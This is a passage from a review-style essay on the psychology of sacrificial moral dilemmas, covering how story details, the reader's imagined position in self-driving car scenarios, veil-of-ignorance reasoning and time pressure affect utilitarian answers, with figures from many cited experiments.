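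The researchers then asked people who had chosen to do nothing what they would pick if doing nothing were not an option. Across the two versions of the second experiment, 37 of these 62 people chose to drop the man and 20 chose to divert the boxcar. In a third experiment, other participants rated diverting as more moral than dropping when they saw only one of the two (6.0 against 5.0 out of 10). When they compared the two directly, they judged dropping to be very slightly more moral.

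People who would rather not harm anyone often choose the option with fewer deaths when every option involves harm. This may help explain why the 2016 answer options, which described both choices as a sacrifice, drew more utilitarian responses than the plain question about the trap door.

Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, also avoided calling a refusal a sacrifice. They told 94 English and 94 Chinese participants what would happen if the participants acted and if they did nothing. For each dilemma, participants estimated how many out of 100 other people would find the act morally acceptable, and then how likely they were to do it themselves, from 0 to 100%.

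Both groups gave clearly lower ratings for pushing a man than for flipping a switch. Across all the dilemmas and both questions, average ratings ranged from 25 to 62 in the English group and from 20 to 55 in the Chinese group. Only the estimates of how many others would accept flipping the switch averaged above 50. People's ratings of their own likelihood of acting averaged below 50 even for the switch, which means they leaned towards refusing.

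The gap between pushing and flipping a switch therefore remains when both courses of action are described. This isn't a perfect test of full information, because the footbridge story is less complete. Readers of the switch story learn that the train will miss the one person if they do nothing, whereas readers of the footbridge story learn only that it will hit the five and have to infer that the large man will be safe. The missing detail could explain some of the gap, but people's reluctance to use the trap door in a story that included it suggests that it doesn't explain all of it.

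Jiang and Harvey also varied how badly the train would hurt people. In half of the dilemmas it would kill anyone it hit, and in the other half it would injure them severely but without life-changing consequences. This large difference had no detectable effect on the answers in either group, although we might expect people who refuse to kill to be more willing to injure someone who will recover.

### Taking the story away

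In a more drastic test, reported in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024) gave 167 French psychology students the usual stories for three personal dilemmas, including the footbridge, and gave another 167 only the questions. The footbridge question alone mentioned pushing a stranger on to the tracks to stop a runaway trolley and save five workmen. The story added that the five would otherwise die and that there was no other way to save them, and spelled out that the stranger would die and the five would live.

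Each student rated from 1 to 6 how appropriate the act was, and then how willing they were to do it. The story made no difference to the ratings of appropriateness, but it raised willingness to act by half a point (95% interval 0.29 to 0.71). Most students still leaned towards refusing, with average willingness across the two groups at 2.3, below the midpoint of 3.5.

This gives some support to the view that facts make people more utilitarian, but it also raises two difficulties for the usual reading of the 2016 experiment. First, Kusev and colleagues had asked which option was more appropriate, and here the story did not change judgements of appropriateness. Second, supplying nearly the whole story moved willingness to act by about half a standard deviation, whereas the 2016 changes moved answers by the equivalent of 1.4 standard deviations. The comparison is loose, since the students answered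 on a scale and were missing a different set of facts, but it would be odd if the last small piece of a story mattered so much more than the rest.

Carron and colleagues also examined whether students doubted the scenarios. Those who had read the stories found it slightly more plausible that the sacrifice would work and that there was no better alternative (3.3 against 3.0 out of 6). In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third factor, plausibility accounted for only 0.08 points of the half-point rise in willingness to act. This may be an overestimate, because the students rated plausibility after making their choices, and some may have adjusted their beliefs to match. Doubt therefore seems to explain only a small part of the rise.

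### Facts that lead people to refuse

Carron and colleagues deliberately left out personal details about the victim. They note that such details can make people less utilitarian and cite earlier work on the victim's age, gender and closeness to the reader. In one of those studies, whether the victim was a stranger or a relative affected what people said they would do more than it affected their moral judgement.

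A new fact can favour the sacrifice or count against it, depending on what it is. Someone who learns that the man on the bridge is her brother has more information and may now refuse to push him. A strict utilitarian would say that she is wrong to be swayed. But a utilitarian can also have reason to refuse after learning more, for example if the man is a biochemist about to cure a disease.

How the death comes about matters too. In 2017 the philosopher Peter Railton described how students in his introductory ethics classes answered some new trolley cases. In one, you can wave to five workers so that they step off the track, but another man will see you, step on to it and die. In another, you can beckon to a large man, who will step on to the track and stop the trolley with his body. Of the students, 87% would wave but only 42% would beckon. Railton thought people consider what sort of person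 would do such a thing, and that beckoning a man to his death looks like a betrayal of trust.

But the two cases also differ in the role of the death. The man who dies after the wave plays no part in saving the five, whereas the rescue in the other case depends on the large man being hit. McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024), in *To beckon or not to beckon*, wrote the two missing versions, so that each gesture appeared once with the death as a side effect and once with the death as the means of rescue. They gave all four versions to 305 students. The gesture made no difference to the ratings, but the role of the death did. On a scale from 1 (wrong) to 7 (right), students rated the act 5.0 when the death was a side effect and 3.2 when it was the means.

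In a second study, with 2,213 participants, McHugh and colleagues varied bodily force as well, using several new stories alongside the trolley. Their statistical model of all the answers implies roughly these rates of acceptance:

| | No bodily force | Bodily force |
|---|---|---|
| The death is a side effect | 79% | 67% |
| The death is the means of rescue | 55% | 47% |

Acceptance fell by 8 to 12 percentage points when the act required force, and by 20 to 24 when the rescue depended on the victim's death. In every case one innocent person would die and five would live. People who learned that the plan used someone's body to save the others had all the information about the outcome and still refused more often.

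One of the stories shows how much the setting matters. A suicide bomber is running towards the closing doors of a crowded bus, and you can save the passengers by pushing a large man, who is getting off, into the bomber's path. Both men will die in the explosion. As in the footbridge dilemma, you would be using bodily force and using a man as a means, yet 56% of participants accepted the push. When the man's death was a side effect of blocking the door, 72% accepted it.

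McHugh and colleagues suggest that people may find the bus story easier to believe, since one man can plausibly knock another over but it is hard to believe that a man's body would stop a trolley. They cite a 2019 study by Körner, Joffe and Deutsch in which people gave more deontological responses when dilemmas contained more implausible elements. But McHugh and colleagues did not measure plausibility themselves, and the bus case is unusual in other ways. The bomber dies too, and most people are used to some pushing at bus doors.

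Suppose that someone cares only about the number of deaths and thinks the push has a probability *p* of stopping the trolley. If it fails, all six people die. The expected number of deaths is then 1 + 5(1 − *p*) if she pushes and 5 if she doesn't, so she should push whenever *p* is greater than one in five, even if she thinks the plan will probably fail. She should refuse only if she thinks the chance of success is lower than that, and a reader who took the physics seriously might well think so.

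Doubt that the sacrifice is the only way to save the five is different, because someone who believes she could save them without killing anybody has an excellent reason not to push, whatever moral theory she holds. In the study by Carron and colleagues, students gave an average of 3.8 out of 6 to the idea that the sacrifice would save the five, but only 2.6 to the idea that there was no better alternative.

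## Telling people they could be passenger or pedestrian

In most of the dilemmas so far, the person answering was in no danger. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, she may be one of the people who die, so experimenters have to decide what to tell her about her own position as well as the outcomes. Some of the researchers who ran the 2016 trolley experiment think most studies tell her too little. They argue that a survey leaves out half of the situation if it puts her in the car without mentioning that she could have been a pedestrian. They think people give more utilitarian answers when they consider both positions.

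### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

The argument started from six surveys reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016). In the basic scenario, one person is riding in a self-driving car when ten pedestrians appear in front of it, too close for it to brake in time. The car can swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger, or stay on course and kill the ten. Respondents rated swerving as more moral, but were reluctant to buy a car that would do it, especially when they imagined family members riding with them. They also disapproved of laws that would force cars to swerve, and said such laws would make them less likely to buy a self-driving car.

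Later accounts differ on which car people preferred when they imagined riding alone. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) describes a slight preference for buying the car that swerves, while a review by Martin and colleagues describes a preference for the car that protects its passenger. In both accounts, people approved of the swerving car more than they wanted to own it.

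Bonnefon and his co-authors called this a social dilemma. Everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer is safer in a car that protects her first. Her two answers are consistent. She can think that cars should swerve and still not want to be inside one that does, just as she can think a tax is fair and still hope to pay less of it. A critic who calls the gap between her answers a mistake has to show that buyers overlooked something.

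Martin, Kusev, Cooke and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also called *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, suggested that respondents may not have realised that car buyers are also pedestrians. The surveys never asked them to imagine themselves as pedestrians. The commentary had no data of its own.

Car buyers also walk, which gives them a selfish reason to care about other people's cars. When a buyer is on foot, her safety depends on the cars driving past, and her own car's programming doesn't affect it. Remembering that she walks gives her a reason to want a law that makes every car swerve, or to hope that her neighbours buy cars that do. It gives her no new selfish reason to buy one herself, so she faces the same social dilemma. The commentary did propose asking people how willing they would be for others to buy each car, which could have separated the two attitudes.

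### Putting the reader on the road as well

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 300 people each. Half of the participants read that they, or somebody else, were the passenger. The other half read that this person "could be the sole passenger" or "could be one of the 10 pedestrians". The other person was a character called Sam in the first experiment and an unnamed stranger in the second. The third compared riding alone with riding with a family member, and the family version had 20 pedestrians instead of 10.

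Participants rated how morally appropriate it was to programme a car to swerve, and separately to stay on course. In the first two experiments they also divided an imaginary £50,000 between the two cars. In the third they rated how willing they would be to buy and to ride in each. The researchers subtracted the answer for the staying car from the answer for the swerving car, so positive numbers favour swerving:

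| Measure | Passenger's position only | Both positions |
|---|---|---|
| Moral rating, first experiment | +1.2 | +5.0 |
| Moral rating, second experiment | +1.1 | +4.5 |
| Spending, reader involved, first experiment | −£10,040 | +£30,027 |
| Spending, reader involved, second experiment | −£5,973 | +£28,360 |
| Spending, Sam involved, first experiment | +£10,640 | +£32,813 |
| Spending, stranger involved, second experiment | +£11,307 | +£30,813 |
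| Willingness to buy, third experiment | −1.1 | +2.9 |
| Willingness to ride, third experiment | −1.3 | +2.9 |

In the first experiment, readers told they were in the car gave the swerving model about £20,000 of their £50,000, while readers told they could be in either position gave it about £40,000. The gap between approving of the car and paying for it disappeared. Moral ratings rose by about 1.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second, both large effects.

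The third experiment also shows that taking the passenger's position can change the moral judgement itself. When the text gave only that position, readers who imagined being alone in the car still judged swerving more appropriate than staying, by 1.1 points. Those who imagined a family member beside them judged staying more appropriate, by 1.2 points, although staying would kill 20 people. When the text gave both positions, the two groups favoured swerving by 4.35 and 3.8 points respectively.

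Martin and her co-authors call the longer text full "perspective-taking accessibility" and the shorter one partial. But the longer text adds a position while leaving out a fact that readers of the shorter text have, which is exactly where they are. "Full" therefore means something different here than in the 2016 trolley experiment, where the full description gave readers at least as much information as the partial one.

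The two-position version also makes the spending question odd. Someone who buys a car for herself will normally be inside it when it crashes, but here she is pricing a car that may be about to run her over. Her answer shows which programming she prefers when she doesn't know where she will be, which is much less informative about what she would buy knowing she would be the passenger. Participants also had to spend the whole budget, so somebody who wanted neither car still had to divide the money. The third experiment dealt with this by asking about willingness, but the researchers reported differences between the two cars, and a difference of 2.9 could come from somebody who is keen on one car or from somebody who is lukewarm about one and hates the other.

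The researchers also concluded from a mediation analysis that people's moral judgements had influenced their purchases. Participants gave these answers one after another, in random order, so liking a car could equally have led them to call it moral.

Martin's (2020) doctoral thesis, *The Construction of Utilitarian Moral Behaviour*, describes nine experiments on accessibility, some of which appear to be the ones in the article. She reports that the preference for the swerving car held whether people rated the cars or chose between them, and whether they answered immediately or after conscious or unconscious thought. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one way of asking, though the objection about the showroom still stands.

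### Equal odds per person and even odds per role

The two-position text resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. As *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* explains, people who don't know how a principle will affect them cannot tailor it to their own advantage.

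*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) tested the veil as a reasoning exercise in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. In the car dilemma, participants imagined having an equal chance of being any of the ten people involved, one passenger and nine pedestrians. They read their chances of living and dying under each law and were told to answer purely from self-interest.

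Martin and her co-authors wanted even odds between the two roles instead. The difference matters a good deal. If *q* is your chance of being the passenger, your chance of living is 1 − *q* if the car swerves and *q* if it stays on course. With one passenger and nine pedestrians, this gives:

| What you know about your position | Chance of living if the car swerves | Chance of living if it stays |
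|---|---|---|
| You are the passenger | 0 | 1 |
| Equal odds of being each person (*q* = 1/10) | 9 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Even odds of each role (*q* = 1/2) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |

Self-interest favours swerving when *q* is below one half, and favours neither option when *q* is exactly one half. Martin and her co-authors are therefore right to object that Huang's participants could have picked the utilitarian answer simply to stay alive. Their description of the choice as one between a risk-averse option and a risk-seeking one is less apt, because people who want to live don't need to be cautious by temperament to prefer a nine-in-ten chance of survival to a one-in-ten chance.

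They then argue that their own participants, with even odds, had no selfish reason to choose either car, so their answers must show concern for others. In the later review, Martin and colleagues call this design "riskless". (A reader with even odds has one chance in two of dying whatever she chooses, so the risk is the same on both sides rather than absent.)

In the text quoted in the article, the reader is told that she could be the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians, but not how likely each is. She may well assume that she could equally be any of the eleven, which would give her a ten in eleven chance of surviving if the car swerves and a one in eleven chance if it doesn't. Anyone who thought she was more likely to be on the road than in the car had a selfish reason to want the car to swerve, which the design was meant to rule out.

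If the participants did think in terms of even odds, their strong preference for swerving must have come from something other than their own safety, most plausibly from the fact that ten is more than one. That would be decent evidence that they cared about the number of deaths. But it would not make even odds per role a good model of impartiality. With nine pedestrians, the passenger's position gets a weight of one half and each pedestrian's gets one eighteenth, so the passenger counts for as much as all nine pedestrians together. A purely selfish chooser would be indifferent between saving one person and saving nine, or even ninety. Even odds remove self-interest from the decision, so the choice depends on whatever concern the participant already has for the larger number. An experimenter could check this by stating fixed odds of one in two and varying the number of pedestrians. If people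 chose to swerve more often as the number rose, they would be responding to the head count.

In the versions about Sam and the unnamed stranger, the reader's own life was not at stake. Readers who saw only the passenger's position already spent about £11,000 more on the swerving car. Telling them that Sam or the stranger might be a pedestrian raised this by roughly another £20,000, so the longer text does more than remove selfishness. Readers may side with whichever person the story is about, and stop siding with the passenger once that person could be a pedestrian instead. This supports the view that surveys written from the passenger's position bias the answers, even among people with nothing to lose. It doesn't show that the new answers are impartial, since a reader who simply wanted Sam to survive could work out Sam's odds just as she would her own.

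### Prudence first, other people later

Participants' choices behind Huang's veil were prudent and, taken alone, tell us little about their morals. But people who had first done the exercise then gave more utilitarian answers to a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a question about policy for self-driving cars. They were also more likely to favour the more effective of two charities when deciding on a real donation. Huang and colleagues conclude that impartial thinking carried over from the exercise, and that anchoring, reasoning about probabilities and ordinary perspective-taking cannot explain the change. The objection from Martin and her co-authors applies to the exercise but has less force against these later choices, because donating to a charity does not improve the donor's own odds of survival.

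The veil exercise gives people no reason to care whether somebody dies by a push or by a switch. A selfish chooser with an equal chance of being anybody will want as many survivors as possible, no matter who has to do what to save them. But Ines, who would turn the trolley but not push the man, objects to the pushing. She could agree that six strangers who didn't know their places would all vote for the push, and still refuse to do it. More utilitarian answers after the exercise could therefore mean that it made people more impartial, or that it made them stop thinking about the act for a while.

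Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialist approaches to ethics. The experiments cannot establish that much, because arithmetic already favours saving the larger number for anyone who is self-interested and has equal odds of being each person. The economist John Harsanyi developed this version of the veil and gave it a formal defence. Rawls thought that people behind the veil should instead make the worst position as good as possible, a rule known as maximin. Participants cannot choose this when their only options are to swerve or stay.

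### A third option behind the veil

*Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) presents a car with one passenger heading for two pedestrians, with a third pedestrian just behind them. Participants knew they could be the passenger or one of the pedestrians, and chose among three programmes described only by each person's chance of survival. The last two columns below, calculated from the researchers' figures, give a participant's own chance of survival under each way of understanding the odds.

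| Programme | Passenger | Pedestrians 1 and 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Own chance, equal odds per person | Own chance, even odds per role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1% each | 99% | 50% | 66% |
| Save the most people | 1% | 99% each | 99% | 74.5% | 50% |
| Maximin | 42% | 38% each | 90% | 52% | 49% |

In the first study, 239 Italian participants went through three stages in a fixed order. They first saw the percentages without labels, then with the four roles attached, and finally learned which person they were. Bruno and colleagues expected maximin to do best without labels and the utilitarian programme, which saves the most people, to do best with them. Instead, the share choosing the utilitarian programme fell from 64% without labels to 52% with them, while the share choosing maximin rose from 33% to 42%. Hardly anybody chose to protect the passenger at either stage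 (4% and 6%).

Without labels, only the numbers distinguished the four positions, so a selfish reader would presumably treat them as equally likely and choose to save the most people. The third of participants who preferred maximin accepted a 52% chance of survival when they could have had 74.5%. Bruno and colleagues say that maximin's expected value is only just below that of the utilitarian programme, but their figures are 2.08 and 2.98 survivors. Caution is no reason to prefer maximin, Rawls's rule, when the only outcomes are living and dying and maximin lowers the chance of living. These participants probably wanted to share out the danger, or could not bring themselves to leave anyone with a 1% chance of survival.

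If participants in the labelled stage had assumed they were equally likely to be the passenger or a pedestrian, self-interest would have favoured protecting the passenger, because the third pedestrian survives under that programme too. Only 15 of the 239 chose it. Either people weren't choosing selfishly, which would support Martin and her co-authors, or they weren't dividing the odds by role, which would undermine the assumption behind the team's experiments. We can't tell which from this study.

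Once participants learned whether they were a passenger or a pedestrian, their answers moved towards protecting themselves. Of the pedestrians in the car's path, 72% chose to save the most people, which also saved them. Only 28% of passengers did the same. Another 28% chose to protect the passenger, and 44% chose the maximin option, which gave them a fair chance of surviving without making the pedestrians almost certain to die.

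A second study, with 76 people, presented the stages in random order and used more scenarios. Maximin now came first behind both veils, with 51% against 46% for saving the most people when the roles were hidden, and 57% against 38% when they were shown. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through social networks rather than a paid panel, so the random order may not be the only reason for the change. Still, the results make it hard to maintain that people simply become utilitarians when they don't know their own position. Quite a few seem to prefer maximin, an option that earlier experiments hadn't offered.

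### Answering from one position at a time

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies in which people imagined being the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, without a veil of ignorance, and chose how the car should behave. In the first study, one passenger faced one pedestrian, so either choice would save one person. People who imagined being the pedestrian chose the pedestrian's death 23% of the time, compared with 32% for those who imagined being the passenger and 31% for observers.

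Position mattered, but not enormously. Two thirds of the people given the passenger's position still chose to sacrifice the passenger. They were judging how a car *should* behave, and self-interest seems to affect that judgment less than it affects which car people choose to buy.

The observers' answers support the critics of one-sided surveys. Across the six online studies, observers answered much like passengers and differed from pedestrians. Frank and colleagues think this is because most of their participants often travelled by car, and they warn that a survey of the American public will probably over-represent the passenger's view. If so, leaving a reader's position unspecified doesn't make the question neutral. But in the seventh study, run in a Danish laboratory, observers' answers fell between those of the other two groups.

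Frank and colleagues also varied how long people had to decide, giving some less than five seconds and others 30 seconds online or 60 in the laboratory. In the third study, with two passengers and one pedestrian, only 4% of hurried people in the pedestrian's position chose the pedestrian's death, compared with 60% of unhurried people. In the passenger's position, the figures were 29% and 50%. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers had excluded everyone who answered too slowly in the hurried groups or too quickly in the others, so the size of the difference between hurried and unhurried people is doubtful.

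Across the six online studies, position reliably affected decisions only when people had to hurry, which suggests that some people disregard their own position if they have time to think. In the laboratory, where 128 people each made 84 decisions, position still mattered when they had more time. Even with up to a minute for each decision, they sacrificed the pedestrians 58% of the time as passengers and 43% of the time as pedestrians. Everyone in the laboratory answered from all three positions in turn, so by the last round they had imagined being both in the car and on the road, but they still tended to favour their own side.

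## How much thought a utilitarian answer takes and what concern it expresses

Frank and colleagues hurried some of their participants to find out what people choose when they can't think for long. Other psychologists have done the same with trolley problems to test dual-process theory. According to the theory, people need slow, controlled reasoning to accept the sacrifice, so they should refuse more often when they are in a hurry or have something else on their minds. If that is right, refusing would be a product of limited processing, and the extra people who accepted the sacrifice in 2016 might have got further in their thinking.

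One can also argue that utilitarian answers take less thought. Anyone can see that five is more than one, but it may take more thought to work out why that might not settle the matter. On this view, someone who accepts the sacrifice straight away is taking a shortcut.

### Distracted and hurried people

In 2008, Greene and colleagues had 82 students judge dilemmas like the footbridge while digits scrolled across the screen below the text. In one condition, the students also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. Psychologists call such a task cognitive load because it takes up working memory that people could otherwise use for the dilemma. Tinghög and colleagues note in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016) that load slowed utilitarian answers by about 0.75 seconds but did not make them less common. It did not affect how quickly people refused.

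Greene and colleagues had predicted that load would make utilitarian answers slower, rarer or both. This prediction is easy to satisfy because either effect would be enough, and Quinlan and Cohen count the result as only partial support. If people need spare capacity to reach the utilitarian answer, some should fail to reach it under load. These students all seem to have reached it, but slightly later. They had no deadline, though, so they may have made up for the distraction by taking longer.

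Suter and Hertwig (2011) varied how quickly people answered moral dilemmas. In one experiment, 67 students answered either under time pressure or after a delay. In another, 80 students read instructions either to deliberate or to answer quickly and intuitively. Hurried people accepted the sacrifice less often in "high-conflict" personal dilemmas, meaning those on which participants disagree considerably. Dual-process theory predicts this result, but there is a simpler explanation. Saying no usually also means doing nothing. Cummins and Cummins suggest in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012) that people may just say no to a difficult question when they have no time to consider it.

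In one experiment by Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), 213 people had to remember a pattern of dots, judge a dilemma in which a sacrifice would save either five people or 500, and then reproduce the pattern. Fewer people accepted the sacrifice when the pattern was harder to remember, but only if it saved five; if it saved 500, the pattern's difficulty made no difference. The obvious reading is that a large enough benefit makes the utilitarian answer easy enough for a distracted person to reach.

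Critics cited by Quinlan and Cohen also noticed in the same data that people with an easy pattern accepted the sacrifice about as often to save five as to save 500. The number saved mattered only under heavy load, and in another experiment only under time pressure. The critics concluded that load makes people more utilitarian, but load lowered acceptance at five and did not raise it at 500. Still, their observation counts against the idea that the effort goes into responding to numbers.

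Larger experiments have mostly found no reliable effect of time pressure or cognitive load on utilitarian responses. Tinghög and colleagues tested about 1,100 people, of whom those under time pressure gave the utilitarian response in 48.6% of dilemmas and those who had to wait gave it in 45.3%. Among another 311 people, those under load gave slightly fewer utilitarian responses. Neither difference was statistically reliable. *Pulling the lever in a hurry* (2024) reports no effect of an eight-second limit that included reading time, although with 53 participants it could have missed quite a large one. In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025), load had no overall effect on utilitarian choices, but its effect depended on whether the choice involved acting or failing to act. This would make sense if distraction affects people's willingness to intervene more than their moral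 reasoning. *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* (2026) still starts from the original prediction that hurried people fall back on intuitive deontological judgements.

Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 experiments with 14,003 participants. Experimenters distracted people, hurried them, tired them out beforehand (by keeping them awake, for example) or told them to think carefully. The average effect was in the direction dual-process theory predicts, but only 0.06 standard deviations (95% interval 0.00 to 0.12). For a yes-or-no question, that is the difference between about 49% and 51% saying yes.

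Even this estimate may be too high. Small experiments with contrary results seemed to be missing from the published record, and when Rehren filled in estimates for them, the average fell to −0.02. The average was 0.03 in experiments that used only personal dilemmas, as Greene and colleagues had recommended. It was 0.15 in student samples and in European samples, though Rehren knew of no version of the theory that predicts this. In experiments that confirmed that the distraction or instruction had worked, the average was 0.11, or a gap of about five percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Combining several methods should have strengthened the effect, but experiments that did so found, on average, a slight effect in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

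These results also bear on the 2016 experiment, in which the new description and question together moved answers by the equivalent of 1.4 standard deviations. If people refused under the partial description because they hadn't thought the problem through, more people should accept the sacrifice when an experimenter gives them time and tells them to think, but acceptance barely rises. Kusev and colleagues could answer that people can think for a long time about a partial description without ever asking what happens to the man if nobody touches him. That may be so, but then the problem is what people pay attention to, and extra effort doesn't fix it.

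### What a slow answer means

Much of the early support for dual-process theory came from response times, which are hard to interpret. Someone who answers slowly may have been calculating, or may have known all the relevant facts within a second and then found it hard to choose. A person with two equally good job offers, for example, can take a week to decide between them without doing any arithmetic.

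Rare answers also tend to be slow. If nearly everyone feels strongly that an act is wrong, the few who approve of it will mostly be people who wavered or misread the question. People in the 2016 experiment were also slow to accept the push when few accepted it and quick when most did.

Greene and colleagues reported in 2001 that people who approved of the act in personal dilemmas were especially slow to answer. But some of these dilemmas were not real dilemmas. In one, which the philosopher Guy Kahane cites in Kahane (2015), *Sidetracked by trolleys*, participants had to say whether it was appropriate to murder an annoying architect. No utilitarian would recommend it, and hardly anybody approved. Quinlan and Cohen describe a reanalysis that removed the dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of participants had approved of the act. People were still slower overall to judge personal dilemmas than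 impersonal ones, but those who approved were no longer especially slow.

The theory itself also has a problem. Suppose a fast emotional process produces a "no" and a slow reasoning process produces a "yes". If people answer as soon as either process finishes, the fast one nearly always determines the answer, and conflict slows nobody down. If they wait for both, refusals should be slow too. Quinlan and Cohen point out that one can build a model in which only acceptances are slow, but Greene and colleagues never specified one.

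Gürçay and Baron proposed in 2017 that people have both answers available from the start and weigh them against each other. Response time would then depend on how evenly matched the considerations are for each person, whichever answer she gives. A fair test should therefore compare response times for yes and no where the two answers are about equally likely. In a meta-analysis of response times the same year, Baron and Gürçay found no convincing evidence of a quick refusal that slower reasoning sometimes overrides.

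Two moral theories can conflict over a dilemma without the person answering it feeling torn. Cummins and Cummins found that people decided faster when deontological and utilitarian considerations conflicted than when they agreed. Participants quickly rejected plans that required them to harm someone deliberately and by force. Presumably they saw the benefit but thought it fell far short of justifying the harm.

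### Two answers from the same person

Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people to answer each dilemma twice, first with whatever came to mind and then after thinking about it. In one experiment, 101 people had to give the first answer under time pressure while remembering a pattern of dots. If thinking turns refusals into acceptances, most people who accepted the sacrifice in their second answer should have refused it in their first.

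In the figures Quinlan and Cohen give, about 74% of the pairs of initial and final answers were utilitarian both times, 11% went from refusing the sacrifice to accepting it, and 10% were refusals both times. Roughly seven in eight of the final utilitarian answers had therefore been utilitarian from the start. Deliberation left most answers unchanged, and those it did change moved more often towards the sacrifice than away from it.

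About 85% of the final answers were utilitarian, far more than experimenters usually find for the footbridge dilemma. These dilemmas may have provoked less resistance, and people may need longer to overcome stronger resistance. Even so, the result shows that many people can give a utilitarian answer without much thought.

Kahane argued in *On the Wrong Track* (2012) that dual-process theory makes two separate claims. The first is that automatic processes produce deontological judgements, and the second is that controlled processes produce utilitarian ones. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. Bago and De Neys give reason to doubt the second claim. The first could still be true, because deontological and utilitarian answers could both come quickly to mind. In that case, limited processing would not be specific to either answer.

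### More time at the wheel

Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, tested the effect of time in a driving simulator. Thirty-one students drove at about 35 miles per hour with the brakes disabled. A bus and a truck, one behind the other, came into view in the left-hand lane four, five or seven seconds before the students would reach them. With two seconds left, the vehicle at the back pulled out into the students' lane. The researchers counted a response as utilitarian if the driver avoided the bus, which could be carrying many people.

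Overall, 44% of responses were utilitarian with four seconds of warning, 74% with five and 61% with seven. Wang and her co-authors conclude that more time to process the scene led to more utilitarian choices. The results for the two kinds of scenario make this doubtful:

| Time in view | Truck pulls out | Bus pulls out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 65% (1st in the session) | 23% (5th) |
| 5 seconds | 84% (3rd) | 65% (2nd) |
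| 7 seconds | 90% (6th) | 32% (4th) |

The share rises steadily with time only when the truck pulls out. The researchers suggest that the students may have cared less about the bus because it was a city bus with no visible passengers.

Another explanation is the order of the scenarios, which was the same for everyone. The three truck scenarios came in order of increasing time, so the students also had more practice each time they had more seconds. In the bus scenarios, the share fell from the second event in the session (65%) to the fourth (32%) and the fifth (23%), regardless of how much time the students had. Both trends would appear if the students increasingly just held their course, because they would then hit the truck in one kind of scenario and the bus in the other. An experimenter could settle this by shuffling the order. In any case, the threat always appeared two seconds before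 impact, so the extra seconds gave students more time to look at the traffic but no more time to weigh the choice.

### Reasoning well and deciding what is allowed

Temporary distraction has little effect on how often people give utilitarian answers, but people who are generally better or keener reasoners give more of them. Patil and colleagues (2021) found a positive relationship between reasoning ability and utilitarian judgement, but described the evidence from cognitive load and time pressure as inconsistent. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014) cites earlier work linking such answers to larger working memory and to enjoyment of thinking (need for cognition).

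These are correlations, and people who reason well may differ from others in other ways, such as how readily they accept the premise of a strange story. In *Cold or calculating?* (2013), people with a greater need for cognition approved of more counterintuitive utilitarian acts. But they did not find the questions harder, and scans did not show more activity in a brain area associated with deliberation, so the study found no sign that they worked harder than others to reach their answers.

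Royzman and colleagues (2015) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that people do well on if they distrust the first answer that comes to mind. High scorers were less likely to be either strict utilitarians or strict deontologists. They tended to say that sacrificing one person is permissible but not required. Most experimenters ask only whether the act is appropriate or acceptable, so they count this view as utilitarian.

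### Kahane's argument about the effort

Kahane argues that people who accept the sacrifice are not working out which option produces the most welfare. It takes no effort to see that five lives are more than one, and people who refuse the sacrifice can see it too. For a real utilitarian, the footbridge case isn't a dilemma, because she only has to compare the totals to decide to push.

Kahane argues that most people find these moral dilemmas hard because they believe both that we shouldn't kill people and that we should save them when we can, and the two beliefs conflict. If answering takes effort, that effort goes into deciding which belief matters more in the case at hand. This is more complicated than utilitarian arithmetic, and people may have to do it whichever answer they give.

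He thinks both beliefs belong to ordinary morality. Few people treat the rule against killing as absolute, and most would probably push a man off the bridge to save a thousand others. Those who would push him to save five may hold the same moral theory but set a lower threshold for breaking the rule. Participants also tend to accept some sacrifices and refuse others within the same experiment, which would be strange if they had given up the rule altogether.

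A utilitarian should be willing to sacrifice one person to save two, or fifty to save fifty-one, but Kahane doubts that more than a handful of people would agree. A utilitarian should also think the sacrifice is required, since utilitarianism holds that any other choice is wrong. Ordinary people who accept the sacrifice seem to think only that it is permissible.

### What people think is required

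Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, tested the last point on the switch case, where people are most willing to save the five. In each of five online studies, they divided 100 Americans between two versions of a story about John, who stands at a switch as a trolley approaches a fork. Some people judged whether it was morally acceptable for him to throw the switch, and others whether it was morally required.

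| If John does nothing | If he throws the switch | Question | Said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five die | One dies | Acceptable? | 70–72% |
| Five die | One dies | Required? | 36% |
| Five die | Nobody dies | Required? | 92% |
| One dies | Another one dies | Acceptable? | 22–28% |
| One painting is lost | Another one is lost | Acceptable? | 60% |
| One dies | Five die | Acceptable? | 18% |
| One dies | Five die | Required? | 14% |

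Most people thought John may throw the switch to save five people even though this would kill one, but only about a third thought he must. When the other track was empty, 92% said he must. So they regarded saving the larger number as optional only when someone would die as a result.

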